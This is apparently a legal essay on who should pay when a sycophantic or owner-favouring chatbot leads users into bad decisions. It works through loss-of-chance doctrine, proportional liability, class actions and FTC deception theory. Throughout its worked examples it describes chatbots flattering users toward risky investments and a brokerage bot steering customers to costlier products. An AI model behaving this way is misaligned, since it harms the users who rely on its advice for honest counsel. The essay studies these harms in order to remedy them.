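An all-or-nothing rule gets many cases wrong, but the errors may cancel out overall. Suppose a delivery firm's carelessness might have caused 100 losses of $10,000 each. The probability that it did is 70% for half of the losses and 30% for the other half. Under the rule, the firm pays in full for the first 50 losses and nothing for the rest, a total of $500,000. Its carelessness probably caused about 35 losses in the first group and 15 in the second, so the harm it did also comes to about $500,000.

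Suppose the probability of causation is 30% in each of 100 cases. The firm causes about 30 of the losses, but under an all-or-nothing rule with a 50% threshold, it pays for none of them. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, accepts that such a rule can deter carelessness as well as a proportional one when a defendant's cases fall on both sides of 50%. The exception is a defendant with reason to expect that its cases will fall below 50%, because it would be immune from liability for them.

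A company with a slightly biased chatbot is in that position. It gives the same kind of advice to 100,000 people, and it could learn from its own tests that the bias causes far fewer than half of their bad decisions. The threshold also gives a company with a worse chatbot an odd incentive. If the company reduced the number of users who choose badly from 42,000 to 38,000, its bill could fall from $420 million to nothing, even though the bias would still cause 18,000 losses.

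### What three rules would cost

In the savings example, 23,000 people lose $10,000 each, and the bias causes 3,000 of the losses. Assume everyone who loses money sues and the bias never saves anyone from a bad choice.

| Rule | Each of the 23,000 receives | The company pays | Amount going to the 3,000 it harmed | Amount going to the other 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
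| Full payment to everyone | $10,000 | $230 million | $30 million | $200 million |
| Proportional payment | $1,304 | $30 million | $3.9 million | $26.1 million |

The $1,304 is 3,000/23,000 of $10,000. Everyone gets the same amount because nobody can tell the 3,000 from the rest.

If the company could remove the bias for $10 million, doing so would be worthwhile because it would prevent $30 million of losses. But a company that pays no damages has little financial reason to do it, while one facing a $230 million bill would have reason to spend as much as $200 million on the same repair. Under the proportional rule, the company would spend up to $30 million.

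Proportional liability works only if enough people sue. If only one in ten did, the company would owe $3 million and would save money by leaving the bias in place, so the rule depends on some way to combine small claims.

### A 37.5% chance of survival

American courts came to partial payment through medical cases. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided one of them, *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first saw Dr Neil Birnbaum in 1995 for a routine check-up and complained of heartburn. Birnbaum knew his patient had an unusually high risk of stomach cancer, but he diagnosed reflux without ordering any tests. Matsuyama kept coming back, and by May 1999 he was vomiting and losing weight. Birnbaum then ordered scans, which revealed a tumour. Matsuyama died that October.

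The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent. He would therefore probably have died even with good care, so under the all-or-nothing rule his family could not have recovered for his death. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and awarded the family 37.5% of that, or $328,125.

Chief Justice Marshall upheld the award by redefining the injury as Matsuyama's lost chance of survival rather than his death. The family still had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that Birnbaum's negligence had reduced that chance, but not that it had killed him. In a companion case, *Renzi v. Paredes*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2008) applied the same rule to a patient whose chance of survival had fallen from better than even to less than even.

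The doctrine does not reduce damages when a family proves causation. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider the lost chance only if they decide that the doctor was negligent but did not cause the death. A family that shows a 51% probability that negligence caused the death therefore receives full damages, while a family that falls just short may still receive nearly half.

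By 2015, 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it, according to a survey that Pressman cites. Courts have almost always confined it to medical negligence. Some of Marshall's reasons for this limit apply to chatbots better than others do. Medicine has good survival statistics, but a software company can run randomised experiments, which are often better. Many patients already have poor odds when they see a doctor, just as many people who ask a chatbot about a friend's business already want to invest. In both cases the defendant is better placed than the claimant to prevent the harm. But a doctor undertakes to do everything reasonable to get the best result for a patient, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has not obviously promised anything similar. If a court extended the doctrine to AI, it would probably do so first in a case where a chatbot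 told someone like Matsuyama that he only had reflux.

### Why English judges refused

Stephen Hotson fell out of a tree and broke his hip, and a hospital failed to notice the fracture for five days. The joint never recovered. The trial judge thought there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved it, and he awarded damages for the loss of that chance. In 1987 the House of Lords unanimously reversed the award. When the boy reached the hospital, either enough of his blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint or they hadn't, which Baroness Hale later compared to a coin that had already landed. They probably hadn't, and on that finding he had no chance left for the hospital to take away.

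The House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005) was a harder case because the patient's outcome was arguably still undetermined when the doctor made his mistake. Dr Scott told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the nine-month delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The judges rejected his claim by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought the existing rule close to arbitrary because a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can get compensation, but one whose chance falls from 40% to zero cannot. Lord Hoffmann replied that something determined how Gregg's cancer would progress, even if no doctor could say what, and that the law deals with such ignorance through the burden of proof.

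Hale worried about how allowing claims for lost chances would affect other cases, because a lawyer can rephrase almost any claim about a lost leg as a claim about a lost chance of keeping it. If claimants could choose between the two, they would get full damages when the probability of causation was above 50% and partial damages when it was lower, so defendants would nearly always pay. If the law allowed only claims for lost chances, many people who now recover in full would get less. For example, a patient with a £100,000 injury that good care had a 90% chance of preventing would receive £90,000. Hale thought the change would cause more problems than it solved, and Hoffmann thought that only Parliament should make it.

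Even Nicholls's dissent would have done little for the investor. He would have compensated only people who were already ill when the doctor was negligent, and only for a significant loss, such as losing a one in four chance entirely. By comparison, the bias raised the average user's risk of a bad choice by three percentage points.

### What the claimant would have done

English courts compensate people for lost opportunities when the outcome depended on somebody else. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman reached the later stages of a beauty contest, but the organiser did not tell her in time about the interview where judges would choose the twelve winners. Nobody could say whether she would have won, so she received damages for the lost chance.

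The Court of Appeal worked out how this applies to bad advice in *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995). Allied Maples had bought businesses from another group, Gillow, and its solicitors had negligently advised it about protection against hidden liabilities. Good advice would have helped only if Allied Maples had asked Gillow for stronger guarantees and Gillow had agreed. The court held that Allied Maples had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked, because that concerned its own conduct. It could then recover for the lost chance that Gillow would have agreed.

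The UK Supreme Court explained why the line falls there in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019). Vibrating tools had damaged the hands of Frank Perry, a retired miner. He sued his solicitors for the lost opportunity to claim for help with jobs such as gardening and decorating, because they had failed to advise him properly. He had to prove that he would have made an honest claim. The trial judge did not believe that he had needed the help, partly because of photographs of him fishing at a time when he said he had given it up. The Supreme Court agreed that he should get nothing.

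Lord Briggs reasoned that a client is usually best placed to say what he would have done, and that a solicitor's mistake does not normally stop him from proving it, so a court can try the question fairly. But it may be impossible to work out years later how an opponent would have responded to a claim the client never made.

This distinction is bad for the investor. Whether she would have kept her savings after frank advice is a question about her own conduct, so a 40% probability that she would have entitles her to no damages in England. Hoffmann noted in *Gregg* that claimants must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, how someone for whom the defendant is responsible would have acted. A court would probably apply the same rule to what a company's chatbot would have said. Her lawyer could reply that a chatbot's answers are partly random, which makes them more like a lottery than Gregg's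 cancer was.

Other users could recover part of their loss. Suppose an insurer rejects a £50,000 claim from a man who is tired of arguing, and a chatbot agrees with him that an appeal would be pointless. If he proves that he would probably have appealed after frank advice, and that the insurer had a 30% chance of giving in, an English court could award him £15,000. He would still have to prove that the chatbot company owed him a duty and was at fault.

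Not everyone thinks human choices deserve separate treatment. In a comment on *Gregg v Scott*, Stevens (2005) recalls an old judicial remark that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Hoffmann himself said that the line between claimants and third parties rests on policy.

A better reason to treat money differently from health is Hale's point that a chance of receiving money is worth money, while a chance of keeping a leg is a different kind of thing from a leg. A negligence claim is usually weaker when the loss is purely financial, but on this reasoning that could help a user who lost the chance of a pay rise. It would help the investor less, because she lost savings she already had.

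### What a lost chance is worth

Batista and Griffiths's number game illustrates how to value a lost chance. In the game, 29.5% of players who saw random examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. If the prize for finding it had been $1,000, a player's chance would have been worth $295 with the random examples and $59 with the chatbot, so the chatbot would have cost each player $236. The chatbot removed 80% of the player's chance, but damages should be 23.6% of the prize because the chance fell by 23.6 percentage points.

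If every player receives the $236, including the few who won despite the chatbot, the total equals the prizes that the chatbot cost the group. But courts award damages only to people who suffered the bad outcome, and for them subtracting one percentage from the other gives too little. In the savings example, the bias raised the risk of losing $10,000 from 20% to 23%, so subtraction gives $300. Paying $300 to each of the 23,000 people who lost money would cost the company $6.9 million, less than a quarter of the harm, because the other 77,000 users faced the same extra risk but would receive nothing.

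The alternative is to divide the added risk by the total risk. Three points out of 23 is 13%, which is the excess fraction. This gives the $1,304 and the correct total of $30 million. Pressman prefers this ratio method and credits Robert Rhee and Kenneth Simons with the main arguments for it, but nearly all American courts that recognise loss of chance use subtraction. The two methods gave the same answer in *Matsuyama* because the jury treated the patient's whole chance as lost, but they differ greatly when an adviser adds only a little risk.

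### From patients to everyone

In 1984 David Rosenberg, the law professor whose defence of statistical evidence Weinstein borrowed, argued for proportional liability in mass-exposure cases. He wanted a company to pay for the share of disease its product had added to the exposed population, whether that share was above or below half. He thought courts should decide such claims collectively and set compensation by standard schedules, instead of examining each illness as a separate accident. A company chooses how much to spend on safety for a whole population, so Rosenberg thought its liability should depend on the harm to that population.

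Pressman would go further and use partial damages in all tort cases. One part of the proposal, "expansion", would give partial damages to people outside medicine who now get nothing. In one case about a contraceptive device, the claimant's risk of pelvic disease had risen from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, and she lost. Under the ratio method, she would have received between 23% and 47% of her damages. The other part, "symmetry", would reduce damages for people who now win in full. A claimant who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccine that multiplied the risk by about 3.4 recovered full damages, but would have received about 71% of them under the ratio method.

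The second part is less appealing to claimants, but without it the first part makes the company pay for more harm than the bias caused. Of the 5,000 users who had no other adviser and kept pressing the chatbot, 2,500 chose badly, each with a 60% probability that the bias was responsible. For the other 20,500 losers, the probability was about 7% each. If the first group received full damages and the second received partial damages, the company would pay $25 million plus $15 million, which is $10 million more than the harm. If both groups received damages in proportion to probability, each person in the first would get $6,000, each person in the second would get about $730, and the total would be $30 million.

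### Paying the wrong people

Twenty thousand of the investors would have lost their money even with an unbiased chatbot, and each would receive $1,304 for a loss the company did not cause. The 3,000 real victims would each receive $8,696 less than they lost. Proportional payment is less accurate for individuals than no payment. It overpays people the bias did not harm by $26.1 million and underpays the victims by the same amount, for a total error of $52.2 million. With no payment, the error is only the $30 million that the victims should have received.

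This is a serious problem for anyone who sees tort law as corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer repairs the victim's loss. Legal philosophers such as Ernest Weinrib hold roughly this view, as McLachlin did in *Clements*. By that standard, the company owes nothing to the 20,000, and a payment of 13 cents on the dollar hardly repairs the loss of the 3,000.

Nicholls faced the same objection in *Gregg*, where the doctor's lawyers argued that statistical damages would overpay some patients and underpay others. He accepted the logic but thought it would rule out compensation in nearly every case of delayed treatment, even though the doctor's negligence was the reason nobody knew how the patient would otherwise have fared. Likewise, nobody knows how the investor would have fared with frank advice, because the AI gave sycophantic advice instead.

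Corrective justice may also leave more room for statistics than this objection assumes. Pressman cites an argument by Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky that market-share liability fits corrective justice, despite the uncertainty about which company hurt whom. But that argument is harder to extend to the investors, because each DES daughter was injured by one of the companies' pills, while most of the investors were not injured by the chatbot's bias.

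A better defence of proportional payment is that it divides the error into smaller amounts. Each victim's shortfall drops from $10,000 to $8,696, and nobody receives a large windfall. Before anyone knew who would lose money, every user had the same reason to prefer a company that would pay for the harm it added. That makes proportional liability look more like insurance than repair. Someone who cares mainly about deterrence can accept this, because the company pays the right amount whoever receives it, but someone who cares mainly about corrective justice would have reason to prefer a fine, which at least would not be described as compensation.

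Symmetry would reduce payments to claimants with strong evidence. A user whose saved conversation shows an 80% probability that the chatbot changed her mind would receive $8,000 instead of the $10,000 she would get now. Gentry thinks courts adopted loss of chance partly because they misunderstood statistics, and would rather juries used evidence about the claimant to decide whether her injury was avoidable or inevitable. That would help the user with the saved conversation, but the company would owe nothing to the thousands who have no such evidence. A reasonable compromise would reserve proportional payment for groups whose members nobody can tell apart, though lawyers would then argue about who belonged in them.

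### Is added risk an injury?

If a lost chance is an injury in itself, all 100,000 users were injured, including the 77,000 who kept their money. Hale saw the same problem with people who have breathed asbestos but are still healthy. Gregg was still alive when the judges ruled, so nobody knew whether he would survive.

Pressman therefore rejects Marshall's redefinition of the injury. In his account, a claimant must have suffered the actual harm, and the court then awards damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused it. A user who asked the biased chatbot about her savings and then kept them in the bank would have no claim.

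This also answers the worry that a chatbot company would owe something to everyone who received a flattering reply. It does not limit claims by the many people who did suffer a loss. Simons gives the example of a shop that waxes its floor slightly too much. A customer slips who might well have slipped anyway, and Simons doubts that courts would want to award her a small percentage of her damages. Pressman replies that the real problem in such a case is the lack of reliable figures, and would have courts check in each case whether the estimate is too speculative to use.

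### How precise would the estimate have to be?

Marshall did not accept that a low probability is a guess. A well-supported estimate of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51%, because the size of a probability is separate from how confidently anyone can estimate it.

But proportional liability needs a more exact estimate than the all-or-nothing rule, which only requires a court to decide whether the probability is above 50%. In the savings example, the probability is so far below 50% that the details don't matter under that rule. Under the proportional rule, every detail affects how much the company owes. If the bias raised bad choices by two points instead of three, the company would owe $20 million. If the best chatbot it could reasonably have offered would still have left 21,500 people choosing badly, it would owe $15 million. Even an experiment may leave a wide range. The number game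 had only about a hundred players in each group, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 33 points.

Hale expected proportional liability to make expert evidence more complicated and settlements harder to reach, and she was probably right. But a small error in the estimated probability changes the payment only slightly under proportional liability, while under the all-or-nothing rule a small error near 50% can change it by hundreds of millions of dollars. The extra expense would also be easier to justify for one experiment covering 23,000 people than for 23,000 separate trials.

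### Should the people it helped reduce the bill?

In the version of the savings example where the bias ruins 5,000 decisions and rescues 2,000, it does $50 million of harm and $20 million of good. The company would want to pay only the $30 million difference.

The company has a point about deterrence. If removing the bias cost $40 million, the change would not be worth making, because users as a group would gain only $30 million from it. A company that had to pay for all the harm would make the change anyway to avoid a $50 million bill. But corrective justice supports making the company pay for all the harm, just as a surgeon who carelessly injures one patient cannot subtract the lives she has saved from that patient's damages.

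A court may have no choice about deducting benefits if its evidence comes from an experiment. The experiment shows that bad choices rose from 20,000 to 23,000, but not whether the advice ruined 5,000 people and rescued 2,000, or ruined 3,000 and rescued none. Payments based on that increase come to $30 million in either case, so they deduct any benefits whether or not anybody intended it.

The court would have to choose only if the people who benefited formed a recognisable group. Suppose 40,000 of the users are experienced investors. Their bad choices fall from 8,000 to 6,000 because the chatbot defers to their judgment. Among the 60,000 novices, bad choices rise from 12,000 to 17,000. Proportional payment would give each novice who lost money about $2,940, for a total of $50 million. If the company could deduct the $20 million it saved the experienced investors, each of those novices would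 get about $1,760.

That deduction would make the novices pay for a benefit that went to other people. The experienced investors' gains matter more at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the design was defective. They are a reason to find that it was not, but only if the company couldn't have deferred to experienced investors without also flattering novices.

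## Can many small losses be brought in one lawsuit?

Under the proportional rule, each of the 23,000 people who lost money in the savings example would be owed $1,304, and almost none of them would hire a lawyer to collect it. Suppose proving the bias costs $2 million, whether one person sues or all of them do. It wouldn't make sense for one claimant to spend that much to recover $1,304, but if all 23,000 sued together, each would pay about $87. Even a large claim isn't worth bringing if it costs more to prove than it would recover, such as a $100,000 loss that costs $200,000 to prove.

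A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In an American class action for damages, members are included unless they opt out, so the case also covers users who never suspected that the chatbot had harmed them. But a judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The members must be numerous and have legal or factual questions in common, and the people who sue for them must have typical claims and protect everyone's interests. When the class wants damages, the common questions must also "predominate", or outweigh the questions that differ from member to member.

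### One model, many conversations

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), three women wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left most of those decisions to local managers in some 3,400 stores. Justice Scalia wrote that without "some glue" holding the managers' reasons together, one trial could not establish why each woman had lost out. The women's expert thought Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but couldn't say whether stereotypes determined 0.5% or 95% of its decisions.

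Scalia contrasted Wal-Mart with an employer that gives everyone the same biased test, where the victims would clearly have a question in common. A chatbot is more like that test than like Wal-Mart's thousands of managers. One trial could decide whether the model distorts its answers to please people, whether the company knew, and whether it could have offered a better model. A randomised experiment could also provide the kind of figure that the expert in *Wal-Mart* lacked.

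A chatbot can replace one fixed message with millions of different ones. A brokerage's web page shows every customer the same text, but its chatbot might recommend different products to two customers with the same income and debts. If customers claim that the chatbot misled them, a judge may have to read the conversations one by one. A claim about the model's design avoids that problem at first, but individual differences matter again when each class member has to show how the design affected her.

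Sycophancy divides a class more than most defects do, because it favours whatever each user already wanted to do. The AI encouraged users who wanted to invest, but it may have told a user who wanted to leave her money in the bank that caution was wise, and she may have missed a good opportunity as a result. Lawyers could limit the class to people who were leaning towards investing, but they would need the conversations to identify them.

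### A chatbot that favours its owner

Suppose a brokerage that must by law act in its customers' interests uses a chatbot to recommend investment products. A fair chatbot would have recommended the costlier products, which earn the firm more, to 4,000 customers. The firm's chatbot recommends them to 5,000. Experts can show that the bias accounts for the extra 1,000 customers, but not which customers they are, because different fair models would give the same customer different recommendations, and even one model may answer the same customer differently at different times.

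In a class action, a court could calculate the damages for 1,000 customers and divide them among all 5,000. If the costlier products cost each buyer an extra $500, the firm would pay $500,000 and each customer would get $100. This applies the proportional rule to everyone at once and has the same drawback. The firm pays the right total, but individual customers receive the wrong amounts, a problem *Personalized Class Actions* finds in group damages based on averages.

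The 1,000 customers in this example would each have a good claim if anyone could identify them. Other wrongs exist only when the claimants are considered as a group. Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on books by thousands of obscure authors, who sue for a share of its profits. The model would have been too poor to sell if the developer had left out all of their books, but just as good if it had left out any one of them. Even with perfect evidence, no author could show that her own book earned the developer anything, so none would have an individual claim.

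Biased advice has individual victims, like the brokerage's customers, so their lawyer can argue that the valid claims already exist and only the names are missing. An American class action normally combines claims that its members already have, so the authors would need a court or legislature to recognise a new kind of claim that belongs to the group.

### The warning from light cigarettes

A lawsuit over "light" cigarettes suggests that judges may reject even the brokerage customers' argument. Smokers alleged that tobacco companies led them to believe that light cigarettes were healthier than regular ones. Most people who switched took in just as much tar and nicotine, because they inhaled more smoke or bought more cigarettes. The smokers sued under a federal racketeering law that triples damages, seeking $800 billion after the tripling. Jack Weinstein, the judge in the Agent Orange litigation,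 certified the class in 2006. The Second Circuit, a federal appeal court in New York, reversed him in *McLaughlin v. American Tobacco Co* (2008).

The companies had given everyone the same impression, but Judge Walker held that the smokers also had to prove that each of them had relied on it. People chose light cigarettes for other reasons, such as taste or seeming cool. After a 2001 government report found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had done much to reduce disease, sales and prices of light cigarettes hardly moved. The Second Circuit noted that some of the plaintiffs kept buying them after filing the lawsuit.

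The smokers' losses also differed. Those who would otherwise have bought regular cigarettes lost nothing, because the price was the same. Those who would have quit lost everything they spent on light cigarettes, and those who would have smoked less lost part of what they spent. The investors' losses differ in much the same way. Most would have invested the same amount after frank advice, but others would have invested less or nothing.

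Weinstein had planned to solve this problem much as in the brokerage example. A jury would estimate what share of the smokers the companies had deceived, the companies would pay the total into a fund, and smokers would claim from it. The Second Circuit rejected the plan because a rule of procedure cannot enlarge anyone's legal rights, and defendants have a right to pay only for harm they actually caused. The judges expected the total to be astronomical and to bear little relation to the real losses.

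Weinstein himself called the evidence on how many smokers were deceived "quite weak". One expert put the share who smoked light cigarettes for their health at 90.1%, using a method that in effect asked whether people prefer a safer cigarette to a more dangerous one. Chatbot users could offer much better numbers, because an experiment comparing two chatbots would measure the effect of the bias directly. But if no investor can prove her own claim on the balance of probabilities, the company can argue that it owes nothing under existing law, and that a $30 million award to the class would create rights its members never had.

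Two months after *McLaughlin*, the Supreme Court held in *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* that people suing under the racketeering law need not have relied on the lie themselves. That helps a business that loses money because a competitor deceived somebody else, but it does little for a user who claims that her own reliance on the chatbot caused her loss.

### When an average is good enough

The lower courts in *Wal-Mart* had proposed trying a random sample of claims and applying the results to everyone. Another court had done this with 9,541 claims against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, by valuing 137 of them. Scalia dismissed the proposal as "Trial by Formula". According to Law and the Workplace, the Supreme Court held that Wal-Mart was entitled to present its defences to each claim.

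Five years later, the Supreme Court did accept an average. SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* reports that the Court ruled six to two for employees whom the company had not paid for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The class had 3,334 workers at an Iowa meat plant, who had won $2.9 million from a jury, according to Nasser's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*. Tyson had not kept adequate records of the time, so an expert filmed a sample of workers and calculated averages. LexBlog's *FLSA and Mt. Clemens after Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) explains that the workers did similar jobs in the same plant under the same pay policy, so what happened to some of them was evidence about the rest.

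A worker suing alone could have used the same study to show roughly how long she had spent changing. An investor suing alone could use the chatbot experiment to show only a 13% probability that the bias caused her loss, and combining 23,000 such claims doesn't raise the probability for any of them. The ruling could be more useful to the 2,500 people who had no other adviser, kept pressing the chatbot and chose badly. Each of them could use the experiment to show a 60% probability, so they might be able to sue as a class if a court accepted statistics alone as proof.

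*Tyson* also left open how to keep damages from going to class members who had no injury, according to Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* argues that the decisions since *Wal-Mart* require accuracy for each claimant as well as for the group, and that AI could help courts achieve it.

Rerunning the conversations through a better model could help identify which users belong in the lawsuit. If a cancer test were negligently designed, an expert could run every patient's data through a better program and pick out the patients whose diagnosis changes. Doing the same with chatbot conversations would exclude users who would have received the same advice anyway, but it would not show which of the remaining users would have followed different advice.

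### Users who have signed away class actions

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that the company had advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce many bans on class actions in consumer contracts, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that people rarely sue on their own over such small sums.

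OpenAI's terms for American users have included an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, with 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Few people who lose money on a chatbot's advice will have opted out when they signed up. The terms do not usually bind people who never accepted them, such as a user's creditors.

Claimants have put pressure on companies that insist on arbitration by filing thousands of cases at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, at a cost to the company of about $1,900 in fees per courier. Chatbot users could try the same, but each would still have to prove that the bias caused their own loss.

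### Four million iPhones

English law helps the investors even less. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd wanted to represent more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total, for their loss of control over their data. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

Lloyd had tried to avoid individual questions by claiming only for what every user had suffered. Lord Leggatt replied that some people had used the internet heavily and others hardly at all, so the group certainly shared only the fact that Google had placed a tracking file on their phones, which was too trivial to deserve damages. A lawyer who claimed only for what all chatbot users shared could say only that each had used a chatbot that tended to agree.

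Leggatt would have let Lloyd seek a ruling that Google had broken the law, and individuals could then have claimed their own losses. Lloyd had not proposed this because pursuing the individual claims would have cost more than they were worth. American judges can also certify a class for a single issue, such as whether a model is defective, but an investor with a $1,304 claim would then have to pursue it individually, which would also cost more than it was worth.

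Leggatt also accepted that a court could award damages to a whole group if everyone had bought the same product with the same defect, and the defect had reduced its value by the same amount. Chatbot subscribers could argue that they paid $20 a month for an adviser worth less than that because of its bias. They would not have to prove that anybody made a bad decision, but an investor who lost $10,000 would recover only part of the subscription price, and people who used the chatbot for free would get nothing.

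The smokers in *McLaughlin* tried a similar argument. Their expert estimated that light cigarettes would be worth 77.7% less if they were as harmful as regular ones. The Second Circuit thought this was speculation, partly because nobody could say what a healthy cigarette would sell for. Less sycophantic chatbots do exist, so an economist could compare prices. But the comparison might favour the company, because customers who enjoy agreement may not pay more for frankness.

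### Suing whoever built the model

Legislators could make these lawsuits easier by changing what claimants have to prove. For example, they could make a model's developer responsible for a bias that appears in other companies' products. If a bank, a clinic and a budgeting app all use the same sycophantic model, a claim about how the developer trained it raises the same question for all their customers. Colorado took a similar approach to discrimination in its 2024 AI law, which required developers to take reasonable care, although only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

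Copyright claims are easier to combine in one lawsuit if liability begins when a company trains a model than if it begins when the model answers users. Deciding whether the answers copy the books of thousands of authors is hard, because the answers depend on what users typed. A court can more easily check from the company's records whether it trained the model on those books. Even so, Chang argues that most copyright classes seeking their actual losses from AI developers cannot meet the current requirements for certification.

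Blaming the developer for everything its customers do with a model would be unfair. A bank might instruct a fairly frank chatbot to praise every loan application, much as someone might use a word processor to write a libel. Suing the developer also doesn't solve the investor's main problem, which is showing that the bias changed her decision.

### Paying everyone who used it

Legislators could remove that requirement by banning certain systems and letting anyone exposed to one recover a fixed sum. Massachusetts bars employers from making job applicants take lie detector tests. In *Baker v. CVS*, an applicant sued the pharmacy chain over a video interview that software had allegedly scored for honesty. Under the applicant's theory, CVS was liable to everyone it had tested, whatever their score, so a court would not have to determine who would otherwise have been hired.

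In the savings example, the added risk cost each user $300 on average. If the company paid $300 to each of the 100,000 users, including the 77,000 who kept their money, it would pay $30 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. Nobody would have to identify the victims, but each victim would receive only a small part of what they lost.

Federal courts may refuse to award such payments. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked people as possible terrorists because their names matched names on a government list. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of this alert. Congress had set damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful violations of the credit reporting law, and a class of 8,185 people had won about $40 million in total. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to businesses could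 sue over the agency's careless procedures. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files.

The 77,000 users who kept their money resemble those 6,332 people because they faced a risk that never materialised. According to Akin Gump's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, a risk of future harm alone does not entitle anyone to damages in federal court. The 23,000 who lost money have a concrete loss, but they must still trace it to the company, under a standard looser than the but-for test. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) notes that the decision left open whether every member must show a concrete injury before a judge certifies the class. The Supreme Court took a case on that question in 2025 but dismissed it without answering.

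State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on concrete harm, so a state could create fixed damages and let its own courts award them. The law would have to define prohibited systems carefully, because a ban on any measurable sycophancy could cover every popular chatbot. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked raised more points for what the user was leaning toward than against it.

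The fixed sum could also be far too high. Three hundred dollars is right for people deciding whether to risk $10,000, but most people ask chatbots about things with less at stake. If a company had 100 million users and owed each $300, it would pay $30 billion, regardless of how many had only asked for a recipe. A company facing such a bill might settle a weak claim rather than risk a trial.

Fixed damages can grow quickly. An Illinois law on fingerprints and other biometric data allowed $1,000 for each negligent violation, and in 2023 the state's highest court held that the hamburger chain White Castle broke the law every time an employee scanned a finger without proper consent. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people. The legislature then limited each person to one payment. For chatbots, a legislature could also cap the total at the harm the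 bias had caused, but claimants would then have to prove the size of that harm, which would bring back much of the expense that a fixed sum is meant to avoid.

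## Can governments act without tracing individual harm?

A government can sue over a business practice without showing that it changed any particular person's decision. In the savings example, a state might prove that the company advertised its chatbot as objective while its own tests showed a bias. A court could then fine the company and order it to stop, even though nobody can say which 3,000 users the bias harmed. But the state has to prove that the practice was unlawful, and the fine usually goes to the government rather than to the victims.

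### Suing over the practice

The smokers who sued over light cigarettes in *McLaughlin* failed partly because each of them had to prove reliance on the companies' message. The US government sued the same industry under the same racketeering law, but didn't have to show that any individual smoker had believed the message. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public about light cigarettes, among other things, and ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". An appeal court upheld most of her order in 2009. But the government won no money for smokers, because the appeal court had already held that the law allowed it to obtain only orders against future violations.

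Consumer protection laws work in a similar way. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and every state has a comparable law. According to comments to the FTC from the advocacy group Free Press (2026), the agency must prove deception by showing that a company made a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers. It doesn't have to show that any particular customer was misled.

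The ban on unfair practices may suit diffuse harm even better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The bias in the savings example costs the average user $300, and a randomised experiment would be good evidence of that. The company would probably reply that users could have asked someone else, or that the chatbot's agreeable manner helps more people than it hurts.

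The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It first obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. States can often ask for a fine immediately. Florida's law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court treated each of the 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, more than thirty times the harm. A judge who wanted the fine to match the harm could use the same experiment to set it at $30 million.

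New Mexico has already won a large penalty without tracing individual harm, in a suit against Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. According to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury first heard the state's claims of unfair practices, and a judge then heard a separate public nuisance claim. The jury imposed a penalty of $375 million. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the penalty implies at least 75,000 violations, but the state did not have to prove 75,000 individual injuries.

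### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception that might cover sycophancy. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) assumes that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, accurate and objective answers within the limits of the technology. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that, on this view, a company may deceive consumers if it intentionally designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that users would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that these objectives need not be ideological.

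Stanford Law School's article on the Nippon case applies this theory to flattery. When Dela Torre asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's letter, she did not ask it to keep her engaged. But the article presents this application as its author's own inference, because the FTC mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement.

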